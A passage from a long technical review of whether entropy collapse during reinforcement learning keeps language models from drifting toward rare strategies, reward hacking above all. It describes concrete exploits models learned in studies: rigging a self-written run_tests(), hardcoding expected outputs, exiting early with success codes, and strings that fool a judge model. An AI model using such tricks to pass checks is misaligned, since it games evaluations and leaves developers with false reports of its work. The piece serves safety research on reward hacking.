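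Raising the temperature can return entropy to its old value, but that entropy can come from quite different options than before training, because temperature divides every logit by the same number. In the branching example after training, doubling the temperature raises B from 1% to about 9%. It also raises C from one in 5 million to about one in 2,500, a factor of roughly 2,000. A real vocabulary contains thousands of tokens as improbable as C, and most of them are mistakes.

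Shen and colleagues, by contrast, changed coverage with little lasting change in entropy. For a fifth of the training prompts, they gave the model the opening steps of a solution written by a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, and had it finish the solution. Most of these openings were unhelpful or misleading, but they still made the larger model less certain of its next step and produced more groups with mixed rewards.

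Entropy was higher than under plain GRPO early in training but ended at a similar level. Pass@128 was 70.7%, compared with 67.8% for plain GRPO, which recovers about two-thirds of the drop caused by training. But the improvement is fragile. When the researchers used such openings for half of the prompts, pass@128 was only 67.9%. Openings written by other Qwen models helped little; they were more often correct but closer to what the trained model would have written itself. If the main result holds up, it supports Petrenko and colleagues' argument that entropy over the whole run matters more than its final value.

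### Prolonged training

Most of these experiments used fairly short training runs, and critics have argued that longer ones would find new solutions. NVIDIA researchers made this case in 2025 with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which trains for thousands of steps and uses several measures to prevent entropy collapse, including a raised upper clipping limit and a KL penalty whose reference model changes periodically. They reported that ProRL expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

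Whether that is true depends on what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the term "capability expansion" only for problems that the trained agent can solve and the original could not solve in any number of attempts. If both can solve a problem but the trained agent does so more reliably, only efficiency has improved. However, a model that samples from its full distribution could eventually produce any solution, so no problem would strictly meet this definition. Wu and colleagues therefore count a problem as accessible if the model solves it at least once in a fixed number of attempts.

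Their team included four of ProRL's authors, and they applied this test to ProRL and other trained models. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per mathematics problem and at least 1,024 for other tasks. In all six of their main comparisons, the trained model lost more problems than it gained:

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, version 1 (1.5 billion parameters) | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
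| ProRL, version 2 (1.5 billion) | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7 billion) | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 (7 billion) | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron (14 billion) | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14 billion) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Chance will move some problems between the columns, because a model that solves a problem about once in 8,000 attempts will succeed in some tests and fail in others. But chance should produce about as many gains as losses, and ProRL's losses were more than three times its gains. Lucky guesses could explain some of the losses, because the untrained model's answers were more varied. If 5% of a model's responses ended in a random whole number from 0 to 999, it would have about a one-in-three chance of guessing a given AIME answer at least once in 8,192 attempts.

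ProRL's developers were right about some tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, including a graph-colouring task, ProRL version 1 outperformed the original model at every number of attempts tested. On another graph-colouring task, it raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so the improvement was in reliability. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% and the original model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the original model 40%.

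The ProRL result suggests that token entropy can be a poor guide to which solutions a model can still find. On mathematics benchmarks, the ProRL model had higher average token entropy than the original model (0.52 nats compared with 0.44), yet it had lost access to more solutions than it had gained. Over the same problems, the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66 nats.

Wu and colleagues also followed a DAPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to see when the losses occurred. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps. Relative to the original model, the trained model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. On AIME 2025, it briefly solved one more problem than the original model but solved one fewer by the end. Solutions that a model finds early in training can disappear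 later, so a test at the end may miss them.

More rollouts per prompt may help more than extra steps. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, analysed what one update does to correct tokens that happen not to appear in any rollout. When the rewards in a batch are positive on balance, the update lowers the logits of these tokens along with those of unsampled wrong ones. For a token with probability p and N rollouts, the average size of this effect is proportional to

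p² × (1 − p)^N.

With 16 rollouts, the effect is largest for a token with a probability of about 11%, which has enough probability to lose but still has a 15% chance of not appearing in any of them. With 512 rollouts, the peak is much smaller and moves down to about 0.4%. In both cases, the effect is negligible for a token with a probability of one in a million. As in the branching example, options of middling probability are affected most.

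To test the idea, Liu and colleagues took the ProRL model after 3,000 steps, when its improvement had levelled off, and continued training it with either the usual 16 rollouts per prompt or 512. With 16 rollouts, the mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 in 134 hours. With 512, it reached 62.9 in 123 hours and 63.0 in 174. Coding and puzzle scores also rose more with 512 rollouts. The share of rollouts in groups with mixed rewards increased from 41% to 62%.

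These gains are small, between one and about two points of pass@1. They show that the plateau came partly from the training method, but they don't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't solve before. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of rollouts from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the untrained model still overtook the trained one. Nobody has published the same comparison at 512 rollouts.

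In *Ring-Zero*, the largest experiment, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model, starting from a base model that rarely wrote out its reasoning step by step. They describe an early discovery phase, in which the range of problems the model could solve expanded, and then a long sharpening phase, in which it became more reliable within that range. This could reconcile some of the conflicting results, since a comparison that starts after the discovery phase would find only sharpening. ProRL, for instance, began with a model that had already learned long reasoning from a stronger model's outputs.

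Tang and colleagues also compared algorithms on a smaller model with 104 billion parameters. DAPO and CISPO gave more weight to improbable tokens than GRPO did. CISPO keeps learning from tokens that clipping would normally exclude. The share of groups in which every rollout failed fell faster with both methods than with GRPO. Both were also more prone to entropy collapse, although DAPO had raised entropy in the experiments of Jin and colleagues. Small numerical differences between the sampling and training software may explain the contrast, because extra weight on improbable tokens magnified them. A method can therefore make a model better at finding initially improbable solutions while also making entropy collapse more likely.

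In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty prevented that collapse, and without it the reward eventually crashed. Yue and colleagues had found that a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. But Tang and colleagues used a coefficient a tenth as large as Yue's and updated the reference model every 400 steps, so the model could keep moving away from its starting point.

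Even a very large pass@k test provides little evidence about very rare strategies. C. Wu and colleagues made at most 16,384 attempts on any problem, which gives a one-in-a-million strategy less than a 2% chance of appearing. Pass@k also records only whether a problem was solved, so it would not reveal a new strategy on problems the model could already solve. Training generates far more samples. Liu and colleagues generated about 20 million rollouts in their longest run, with 512 per prompt, so a one-in-a-million strategy usable on any prompt would have appeared about 20 times.

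## The case that collapse limits drift toward rare strategies

Even in a very large training run, a one-in-a-million strategy might appear only about 20 times. For it to take over, training has to turn those few appearances into steady growth, which requires four things:

1. The model samples the strategy.
2. The sampled response scores above the average for its prompt.
3. The update makes the strategy more probable on future prompts.
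4. The model samples the strategy again, so that the next update can build on the last one.

If any of these fails, compounding drift stops. Entropy collapse makes the model less likely to sample a rare strategy, both at the start and in every later cycle. It also reduces the learning signal, because more groups of rollouts earn identical rewards.

Extending this argument to exploits is an inference from research on entropy. Cui et al. and Petrenko et al. argue that collapse limits exploration, but they are concerned with useful solutions. Cui et al. chose mathematics and coding tasks to avoid reward hacking, the usual name for learning an exploit, so their experiments don't show whether collapse also blocks exploits.

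Safety writers have made parts of the argument without basing them on entropy. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, argues that reward in practice controls the size of each update and isn't something the network seeks. On that view, a reward the model never receives can't change it. A commenter below the essay blamed most reward hacking on online learning, in which a model trains on its own fresh attempts, and said that learning from a fixed set of past attempts is surprisingly robust to badly specified rewards. A collapsed model falls between the two, since it trains on fresh attempts that are nearly all alike. Another commenter replied that developers want AI to gain new abilities, so a method that is safe because it never tries anything new gives up too much. The same objection applies to relying on collapse to limit drift.

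The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation space* points out that the reward can only evaluate behaviours that the model tries during exploration. It adds that safety discussions have mostly ignored how to shape exploration, apart from the worry that a model might deliberately steer its own exploration.

### Growth with exact gradients

Suppose a model has two strategies for a task. The dominant one earns an average reward of 0.5. The rare one always earns 1, but the model picks it with a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that each update has a step size of 0.1 and uses the exact gradient, averaged over every possible rollout, so there is no sampling noise.

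Under the natural gradient, each logit moves in proportion to its advantage. The rewards differ by 0.5, so the gap between the two logits shrinks by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per step. The rare strategy's logit starts 13.8 lower, which is the natural logarithm of a million, so the two logits are equal after 13.8 / 0.05, or about 276 steps.

| Step | Probability of the rare strategy | Entropy of the choice (nats) |
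|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 0.015% | 0.001 |
| 200 | 2.2% | 0.104 |
| 250 | 21% | 0.516 |
| 276 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 300 | 77% | 0.544 |
| 350 | 98% | 0.115 |
| 400 | 99.8% | 0.015 |

Entropy rises from near zero to 0.693 nats, when the two strategies are equally likely, then falls as the new strategy takes over. It stays below 0.01 nats for about the first 140 steps, roughly half the time needed to reach the peak, so entropy can be low when drift is already well under way. If the choice occurs at one position in a 5,000-token response, even the peak adds only 0.00014 nats to the logged average.

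The plain gradient also multiplies each push by the strategy's own probability p, so the gap between the logits changes by

0.1 × p × (1 − p)

per step. At one in a million, that is one ten-millionth. The rare strategy needs about 10 million steps to draw level, and it spends half of them just getting from one in a million to two in a million. ProRL, one of the longest published runs, had reached 3,000 steps when its improvement levelled off.

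The difference is much smaller for strategies that are merely uncommon. A strategy that starts at 1% probability would become as likely as the common one in about 90 steps under the natural gradient and 1,080 under the plain gradient.

Both figures also depend on how well the dominant strategy performs. If it earned 0.95 instead of 0.5, the natural gradient would need about 2,760 steps. If it earned 1, the rare strategy would have no advantage and wouldn't grow. Training usually improves the dominant strategy before a rare one appears, so an exploit that appears late has a smaller reward advantage, at least on prompts the model has learned to solve.

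Neither gradient closely matches real training. GRPO without clipping resembles the plain gradient, because the total update to a token's probability depends on how often the model samples it. But theorists often treat the natural gradient as the prototype for PPO, whose clipping GRPO borrows, and the AdamW optimizer can magnify weak but steady gradients. The two calculations show that drift toward rare strategies depends heavily on whether a strategy's rarity slows its reinforcement.

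### What theory says about eventual convergence

In theory, a rare strategy is never lost for good under the plain gradient. Earlier researchers had proved that, with exact gradients and a separate logit for every option, training eventually finds the best strategy from any starting point. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, worked out how long this can take. For a single choice, the gap between the model's average reward and the best possible reward after t steps is at most

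1 / (c² × t),

where c is the lowest probability that the best option has at any point in training. If c is one in a million, the formula guarantees a gap below 0.1 only after 10 trillion steps. The two-strategy example does far better than this worst case, but its time still grows in proportion to 1/c.

In one of their examples, an early lead for a worse option can delay learning the best one. Three options pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the worst starts with 94% of the probability. When the best option starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, training gets close to the best policy within 100 steps. When those two starting values are swapped, the policy first shifts toward the second-best option and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

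In the slow case, the best option starts at 1%, which is not very rare. Its reward is initially about 0.85 above the average, but the second-best option's reward is nearly as high and its probability is five times greater, so its probability grows faster. Once the second-best option dominates, the average reward is close to 0.9 and the best option's advantage over the average is only about 0.1. A model that collapses onto a good strategy could be slow to shift toward a slightly better exploit for the same reason.

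Learning can be much slower on tasks with many dependent steps. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a chain of decisions with at most three options at each point. Every option started out equally likely and the gradients were exact, yet the plain gradient needed more than exponential time to get even moderately close to the best policy. The delay compounds because each key decision takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed by the one two places before it. Ignoring constants, if one key decision took 1,000 steps to learn, the one two places later would take about 32,000, and the one two places after that nearly 6 million. This is a deliberately difficult case and doesn't predict how long a language model would take, but it shows that a multi-step strategy can be hard to learn even when no single step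 starts out rare.

The same theory suggests ways to remove the limit. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* also proves that an entropy bonus makes convergence exponentially fast, towards a policy that depends on the rewards and not on the starting probabilities. But the speed still depends on the lowest probability of any option. In the two-strategy example, a bonus with a coefficient of 0.1 would only cut the plain gradient's 10 million steps to about 3 million, and language-model training became unstable at a coefficient of 0.01. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes a stronger remedy, a penalty that grows without limit as any option's probability approaches zero.

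### Growth from sampled rollouts

Real training estimates gradients from sampled rollouts. With 4,096 rollouts per step, a one-in-a-million strategy appears about once in 244 steps, and reward can't directly reinforce it until it is sampled. In that time, the exact natural gradient would have made it almost as probable as the common strategy.

Sampling can also reverse the ranking of the two gradients. In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) studied updates that use only sampled options and divide each reward by the option's probability, which makes the estimate correct on average. The plain gradient still converges on the best option, but the natural gradient can settle permanently on any option, including a bad one. The researchers describe a "vicious circle" in which an option gains probability whenever the model samples it,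 so the model samples it more.

In the two-strategy example, each batch without the rare strategy raises the dominant one's logit by 0.05 and leaves the rare one's unchanged, so the rare strategy's odds fall by about 5%. Over an endless run of such batches, the expected number of appearances totals only 0.084, which gives the rare strategy about an 8% chance of ever appearing. The exact version of the same method would have brought it level with the dominant strategy in 276 steps. If the rare strategy did appear, the correction for its rarity would be large enough to make it dominant in a single update.

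This is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that drift limits itself, but whether any one run is protected depends on chance. Ten independent runs would have a 57% chance of finding the strategy at least once. Mei and colleagues use this fact to design a method that trains several policies and reliably finds a near-optimal one among them.

The 5% decline also depends on rewarding the dominant strategy without subtracting an average reward. GRPO subtracts the group average, so if all eight rollouts make the same choice at a given point, their advantages add up to zero and the probabilities there don't change. Under GRPO, a rare strategy would have to become less likely in other ways, such as through competition among common strategies or updates to shared parameters.

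The plain gradient avoids permanent lock-in, but a single success barely changes the policy. In the example, with the gradient averaged over a batch of 4,096, one appearance of the rare strategy raises its odds by 0.0024%, and twenty would raise them by about 0.05%.

GRPO's normalization helps rare strategies here. A lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of about 2.6, compared with 0.5 in the exact calculation. If every appearance were a lone success, the plain gradient would need about 2 million steps instead of 10 million. But a lone success requires the other seven rollouts to fail, which happens in fewer than 1% of groups if the usual strategy succeeds half the time and in 70% if it succeeds 5% of the time. An exploit should therefore grow fastest on problems the model can't otherwise solve.

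### Which loopholes models exploit

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested how common an exploit has to be before training picks it up. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging whether each answer matched the correct one. These judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare statement that the answer is correct. They tracked 14 of these patterns and used seven judges with different weaknesses.

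They predicted which pattern the model would exploit first from its exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

exposure = responses per step × probability of the pattern × probability that the judge accepts it.

With 256 responses per step, a pattern with a probability of 2% and an acceptance rate of 60% has an exposure of about 3.1.

The model's natural rates were far too low for this. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 responses, about one in 9,200, contained any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the total exposure would be below 0.03. So Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples, and these shares varied between runs so that the most common pattern wasn't always the one the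 judge accepted most readily.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers of that type, accepted by the judge, rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests.

| Type of run | Runs | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns added, hard problems | 21 | 12 |
| Patterns added, easy problems | 12 | 0 |
| No patterns added, hard problems | 3 | 0 |

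In all 12 runs with exploitation, the first exploited pattern was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified this pattern in six of them, and the pattern's initial probability alone in two. Exposure also identified the first exploited pattern in six further runs with only two patterns added, and in three of four runs in which a rule blocked one pattern.

No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. The patterns that took hold had first collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to exploitation. A strategy that starts out in one of every million responses and always earns reward would need about 57,000 steps of 4,096 rollouts to collect 234 rewarded responses at that rate.

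In a separate check outside the 36 main runs, the researchers trained the original model, without adding any patterns, against a judge that other researchers had already seen a model exploit. Five of the 76,800 responses sampled over the whole run showed any of the patterns. At the rate measured before training, there would have been about eight, so the patterns showed no sign of becoming more common.

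The results also support the condition that a strategy must score above average to spread. In one run with a blocked pattern, the predicted winner was text imitating a system message. The judge accepted it 30% of the time but also accepted 26% of the model's ordinary output, so the pattern had almost no advantage and never spread. On hard problems, a rewarded response had an average advantage of 1.7 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. This fits the absence of exploitation on easy problems, although the two sets of problems also came from partly different sources.

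Whether the model kept sampling a strategy also mattered, but this was a less reliable barrier. In four of the runs with two added patterns, the judge accepted the losing pattern more often than the first winner. In one of these, the model had already stopped producing the losing pattern and the winner kept its lead, which is the kind of lock-in the self-limiting argument predicts. In the other three, the model was still producing the losing pattern, which took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the winner and replaced it by the end of the run. The losing pattern's exposure before training in these three runs was between 0.89 and 1.46, below the lowest value that led to exploitation in the main runs. These patterns started at roughly one response in 200, so the runs provide little evidence about much rarer strategies.

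Lyu and colleagues do not report entropy. They trained with DAPO's raised clipping limit, which usually works against collapse, so entropy may have stayed fairly high. The experiment is good evidence that rarity can prevent an exploit from taking hold within 300 steps, whether or not entropy collapses, but it doesn't show that collapse adds any protection. If the researchers' timing formula holds far beyond their data, a pattern with an exposure of 0.03 would take hold after about 10,000 steps, provided the model kept producing it. Some of the protection from rarity may therefore be only a delay.

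### Whether collapse comes first and lasts

For collapse itself to limit drift, it has to happen before the model discovers the strategy. This table gives the average number of appearances at the starting probability:

| Starting probability | With 256 rollouts per step | With 4,096 rollouts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | once in 4 steps | 4 times per step |
| 1 in 100,000 | once in 390 steps | once in 24 steps |
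| 1 in 1 million | once in 3,900 steps | once in 244 steps |
| 1 in 1 billion | once in 3.9 million steps | once in 244,000 steps |

In the standard GRPO run of Xu and colleagues, which used 256 rollouts per step, entropy fell mostly in the first 50 steps. A strategy with a probability of one in a thousand would appear about 13 times in those steps, soon enough for training to reinforce it. A one-in-a-million strategy would have about a 1% chance of appearing, or about 18% with 4,096 rollouts per step. Collapse therefore usually comes too late to stop a moderately uncommon exploit from appearing, but it can come before a very rare one appears.

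Collapse also has to make the strategy much rarer. With 4,096 rollouts per step, a one-in-a-million strategy would appear about 12 times on average in 3,000 steps. If collapse made it five times rarer, as in the earlier branching example, it would still appear two or three times. At 50 times rarer, it would have about a 22% chance of appearing at all. The argument is therefore strongest for exploits that depend on several choices the model has stopped making.

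The protection then has to last until training ends, but a higher sampling temperature, a new set of tasks or one of the remedies for collapse could make the rare strategy common enough to find. Developers have good reason to use these methods, because in experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, the models that collapsed learned their next task poorly.

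## The case that collapse does not limit drift toward rare strategies

### Developers try to prevent collapse

Collapse can limit drift only in runs where it happens, and developers have good reasons to prevent it. On the AppWorld tool-use benchmark, every alternative that Petrenko and colleagues compared with GRPO scored higher, by as much as 11 points. A developer who prevents collapse to get higher scores also loses any protection it provided against drift.

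Several teams have already made that choice. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning model, describes tests on a 3-billion-parameter model. With the same entropy bonus coefficient, entropy fell on mathematics problems but exploded on a mixture of mathematics and code. Raising the upper clipping limit worked better on both, and the developers adjusted that limit by hand. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes an agent that fixes problems in software repositories. Its reward climbed from 0.35 while its entropy declined steadily without collapsing. Agents like this can edit and run code, so they have more ways to tamper with a checker than a model that only writes a mathematical answer.

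*Long-MDR* (2026), which covers agents for long research tasks, describes a way to undo collapse. When entropy keeps falling and reward plateaus, the developers return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. If collapse had stopped the model from trying a rare exploit, this would give the model another chance to find it. The rule would also not trigger while an exploit was taking over, because reward would still be rising and the fall in entropy would look like healthy convergence.

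Some remedies for entropy collapse favour rare strategies directly. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) describes a method that gives extra reward for unusual solution ideas. The method kept entropy higher than GRPO did on three families of models. It is meant to find more correct solutions, but if a checker accepts an exploit, a method like this could reinforce the exploit most strongly while it is still rare.

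High entropy doesn't make very rare strategies common. Most remedies for entropy collapse preserve options that already have a probability of a few percent. A run that holds entropy at its starting value can still leave a one-in-a-million strategy about as rare as before. Lyu and colleagues trained with DAPO's raised clipping limit, which works against collapse, and still found that the rarest patterns didn't take hold within 300 steps.

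Developers can't count on collapse as a safeguard, but it can still happen, even in large runs. Verma's search agent stopped exploring in a project published in November 2026, and Tang and colleagues needed a KL penalty to prevent collapse in a model with 104 billion parameters.

### An exploit can take over first and then lock in

If an exploit spreads before entropy has fallen, collapse helps preserve it. Suppose a model uses an exploit in 99% of its rollouts and makes an honest attempt in the other 1%. With eight rollouts per prompt, 92% of groups contain only the exploit and provide no training signal. Suppose the developers then fix the loophole, so the exploit earns nothing, and honest attempts succeed half the time. The model now has to rediscover the honest strategy, which has become the rare one, and only about 4% of groups contain a success.

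Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows a rare behavior taking over a model's responses. The company trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write short texts under rules such as a fixed number of sentences. It also gave a hidden reward for any text that contained the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned. The word appeared in near 0% of responses at first, then rose to about half of them over roughly 20 steps and kept rising. The variance of the hidden reward within groups of responses peaked within two steps of the point where half the responses contained the word, then fell back to zero. Once every response contains the word, they all receive the same hidden reward, so comparing them no longer makes the word more or less likely.

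Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a related result for flawed checkers, assuming exact gradients. They divide responses into correct ones, exploits (wrong answers that the checker accepts) and rejected ones. If p is the share of all responses that the checker accepts, the log-odds of an exploit relative to a correct response change at the rate

p(1 − p) × (leakage + bias).

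The bias term is never negative, and it grows with the share of exploits among accepted responses, so exploits tend to reinforce themselves as they spread. The leakage term can be negative, but it is positive when the parameter changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct responses.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the checker accepts half of all responses and about 0.01 when it accepts 99%. The mix of exploits and correct answers can therefore shift quickly in the middle of training and then barely change, even if most of the accepted answers are wrong.

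Testing whether takeover usually comes before collapse requires logging entropy and the exploit rate in the same runs. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports both, although its reward came from a learned model instead of a checking program. The experiment started with three versions of a model, each trained on fixed preference data using DPO (direct preference optimization) with a different β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The researchers then trained the three versions against the reward model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and tracked each version's true accuracy.

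The more conservative versions started with lower entropy, exploited the reward model more and then lost more entropy. The self-limiting argument implies the opposite. The proposed explanation is that low-entropy policies produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, so its scores for them are unreliable.

This evidence is weak. Three versions are too few to separate the effect of entropy from the other effects of β, and the comparison doesn't show whether exploitation came before or after the further loss of entropy. The theoretical argument also seems to contain an error. The intended conclusion is that entropy falls as β rises, but the supporting step implies the reverse.

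### The SimHack runs

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) study takeover on a much larger scale. They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts exploit the loophole. If a run never reaches that point, they record its last step.

The study covered 325 GRPO runs with Qwen3 models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, which produced more than 19.3 million rollouts. The runs used 33 training recipes, which differed in settings such as the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per prompt and the learning rate. All the problems came from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises.

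In 305 of the runs, the prompt said that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the model's solution, but didn't show the function. The model could write its own run_tests(), and the flawed checker would run that version. Code earned full reward if it passed either the real tests or the model's own. Deng and colleagues counted a response as an exploit if it wrote tests that passed a wrong solution. They also counted responses that paired a correct solution with rigged tests, such as tests that would accept a placeholder that always returns 0.

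In the other 20 runs, the prompt asked for minimal code that passed the example tests shown, and the checker accepted any code that passed those examples. A model could pass by writing the expected outputs into its code. Deng and colleagues counted a response as an exploit only if it passed every example and failed every other test.

The exploit rate before training did not determine when onset occurred. A model with a higher initial rate could take much longer to reach onset, while one that rarely exploited the loophole at first could quickly come to exploit it often. The timing of onset also varied widely between recipes that used the same starting model.

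More rollouts per prompt could make onset earlier, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit. Putting easy problems first also tended to make it earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when honest successes are too rare to compete with an exploit the model has already found.

In the 20 runs with visible examples, a less common strategy displaced a more common one. At first, most responses that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong solutions, and clear cases of hardcoding the expected outputs were much rarer, but hardcoding eventually dominated.

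Deng and colleagues then built a simulator to predict onset. It tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else for each prompt, and estimates how reinforcing a behaviour on one prompt changes behaviour on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes with the larger one. Its average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates based on five real runs of the same recipe. One recipe had an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because nearly all its runs ended without reaching onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's error was 12.9%.

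One real run of a recipe poorly predicts another because chance affects when a model finds an exploit and how quickly the exploit spreads. Developers can still influence the timing. In real runs, four problem orders chosen using the simulator delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders.

The experiments don't show how rare an exploit can be and still take over. The prompt named run_tests(), which is a strong clue to the exploit. The sampling settings also sharpened the distribution and removed its least likely tokens. At a point with two options, they would exclude any option less likely than about 11%. An exploit could still be rare if it needed several moderately unlikely steps, but the model could not have found one that depended on a very improbable token at such a point.

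Deng and colleagues do not report entropy, so we can't tell from their runs whether takeover came before collapse. However, they plan to release the dataset, which includes the text of the rollouts. Jin and colleagues found that text diversity closely follows entropy, so other researchers could use that text to check whether responses became repetitive before or after onset, without training new models.

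### Whether the models knew about the exploits beforehand

Exploits have also spread in training at the major laboratories. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a reasoning model training on coding tasks had found two ways to avoid unit tests. One ended the program early with an exit code that signalled success, and the other raised an exception that made the test framework skip the tests. The researchers had not taught the model either exploit. However, both use ordinary Python features that are common in public code, so the exploits may have been uncommon but not extremely rare.

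Anthropic researchers did give their models this knowledge in experiments published in November 2025. In the main set-up, they continued training a pretrained model on ordinary documents mixed with 1% synthetic documents describing possible exploits. In another, they put the information in the prompt. The models then learned to exploit the checks during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The researchers said the synthetic documents were needed only to make the models better at exploiting the checks. This suggests the exploits would have been harder to find without help.

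*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used the same two methods with four models. All four began using the exploits, whether they had learned about them from the prompt or from synthetic documents. Telling the models not to use the exploits delayed and reduced the behaviour but did not prevent it. These results show that a known exploit can spread, but they provide little evidence about exploits that start out very rare, because the prompt and documents made these exploits more likely from the start.

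Prime Intellect's word experiments avoid this problem. In one set, the company asked the model for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded a single hidden word in each run:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
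| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. Prime Intellect concluded that no level of rarity is safe and that rare exploits only spread more slowly. The data don't support such a broad claim. All six starting rates are multiples of one in 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single story. Its true starting rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about one in 25,000 to one in 115.

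Even at the measured rate, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps in batches of 128. A one-in-a-million word would appear about once every 7,800 steps. Rarity slowed takeover more than the trend for common words would suggest. Above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling of that rate shortened takeover by three to five steps. If that pattern had held at lower rates, "Tuesday" would have needed about 28 to 35 steps to take over.

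The best answer to the takeover argument is therefore that an exploit must be common enough to appear early and often before it can take over. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, supports this. It describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, which Qwen models learned to use very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for some. Lock-in also isn't always permanent. In three of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second exploit displaced the first.

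Developers can't easily check that an exploit is rare enough, though. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* suggests that an exploit is very unlikely to take over if it is extremely rare relative to the number of responses in a run. To estimate this rate, the researchers gave a model the opening words of reasoning that led to an exploit, counted how often it went on to use the exploit, and corrected for how unlikely the opening was.

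At the first checkpoint, this method estimated the exploit rate at three in a billion, but direct sampling found about three in 10,000. The estimate was too low mostly because early exploits tended to come from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. The model was trained on worked examples, not by reinforcement, but the same error could occur in a reinforcement learning run and lead a developer to dismiss an exploit as far too rare to matter when the model was already producing it.

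### Collapse may be local or temporary

A model whose entropy has collapsed on one kind of task may still vary its behaviour on another. This would fit Jin and colleagues' finding that mathematics training lowered entropy less on instruction-following prompts than on mathematics prompts. A new task or training stage might therefore restart exploration and bring back exploits that had become too rare to appear before.

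This evidence is only indirect, because it measures how uncertain the model was about the words of the prompts, not how varied its answers would be. A model could get better at predicting how mathematics problems are worded without changing the range of solutions it tries. Prompt entropy also fell on both kinds of prompts, so mathematics training had effects outside mathematics.

Petrenko and colleagues' two-task experiment is the best evidence that collapse carries over to new tasks. Models that had collapsed under GRPO learned the second task poorly, while models trained with DAPO or REPO started it with plenty of entropy and kept exploring. If new tasks fully restored a collapsed model's variety, the GRPO models should have done about as well as the others.

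The experiment measured how well the models learned the intended tasks, not whether they found exploits. A collapsed model might be more likely to adopt an exploit that is already fairly common in the new environment. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the hidden word "silver" took over fastest, in 38 steps, when the visible task was too hard for the model to improve on. When the model could steadily improve on the visible task, takeover took 58 to 77 steps. In a model that has lost the ability to learn a new task as intended, an exploit would compete with fewer improvements on the task itself.

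Entropy can also recover during training on a single task. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) describes agents whose entropy rose sharply after they had learned to take valid actions almost every time. Penalising one failed attempt also made similar valid attempts less likely, which moved probability from common responses to less common ones. This happened with several models and two training algorithms.

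A strategy that had stopped appearing could return during such a rise. But in these experiments, the rise came with more repeated sentences and hallucinations. A more random model tries more things, but most of them may be mistakes that earn no reward.

### A narrow distribution can still move

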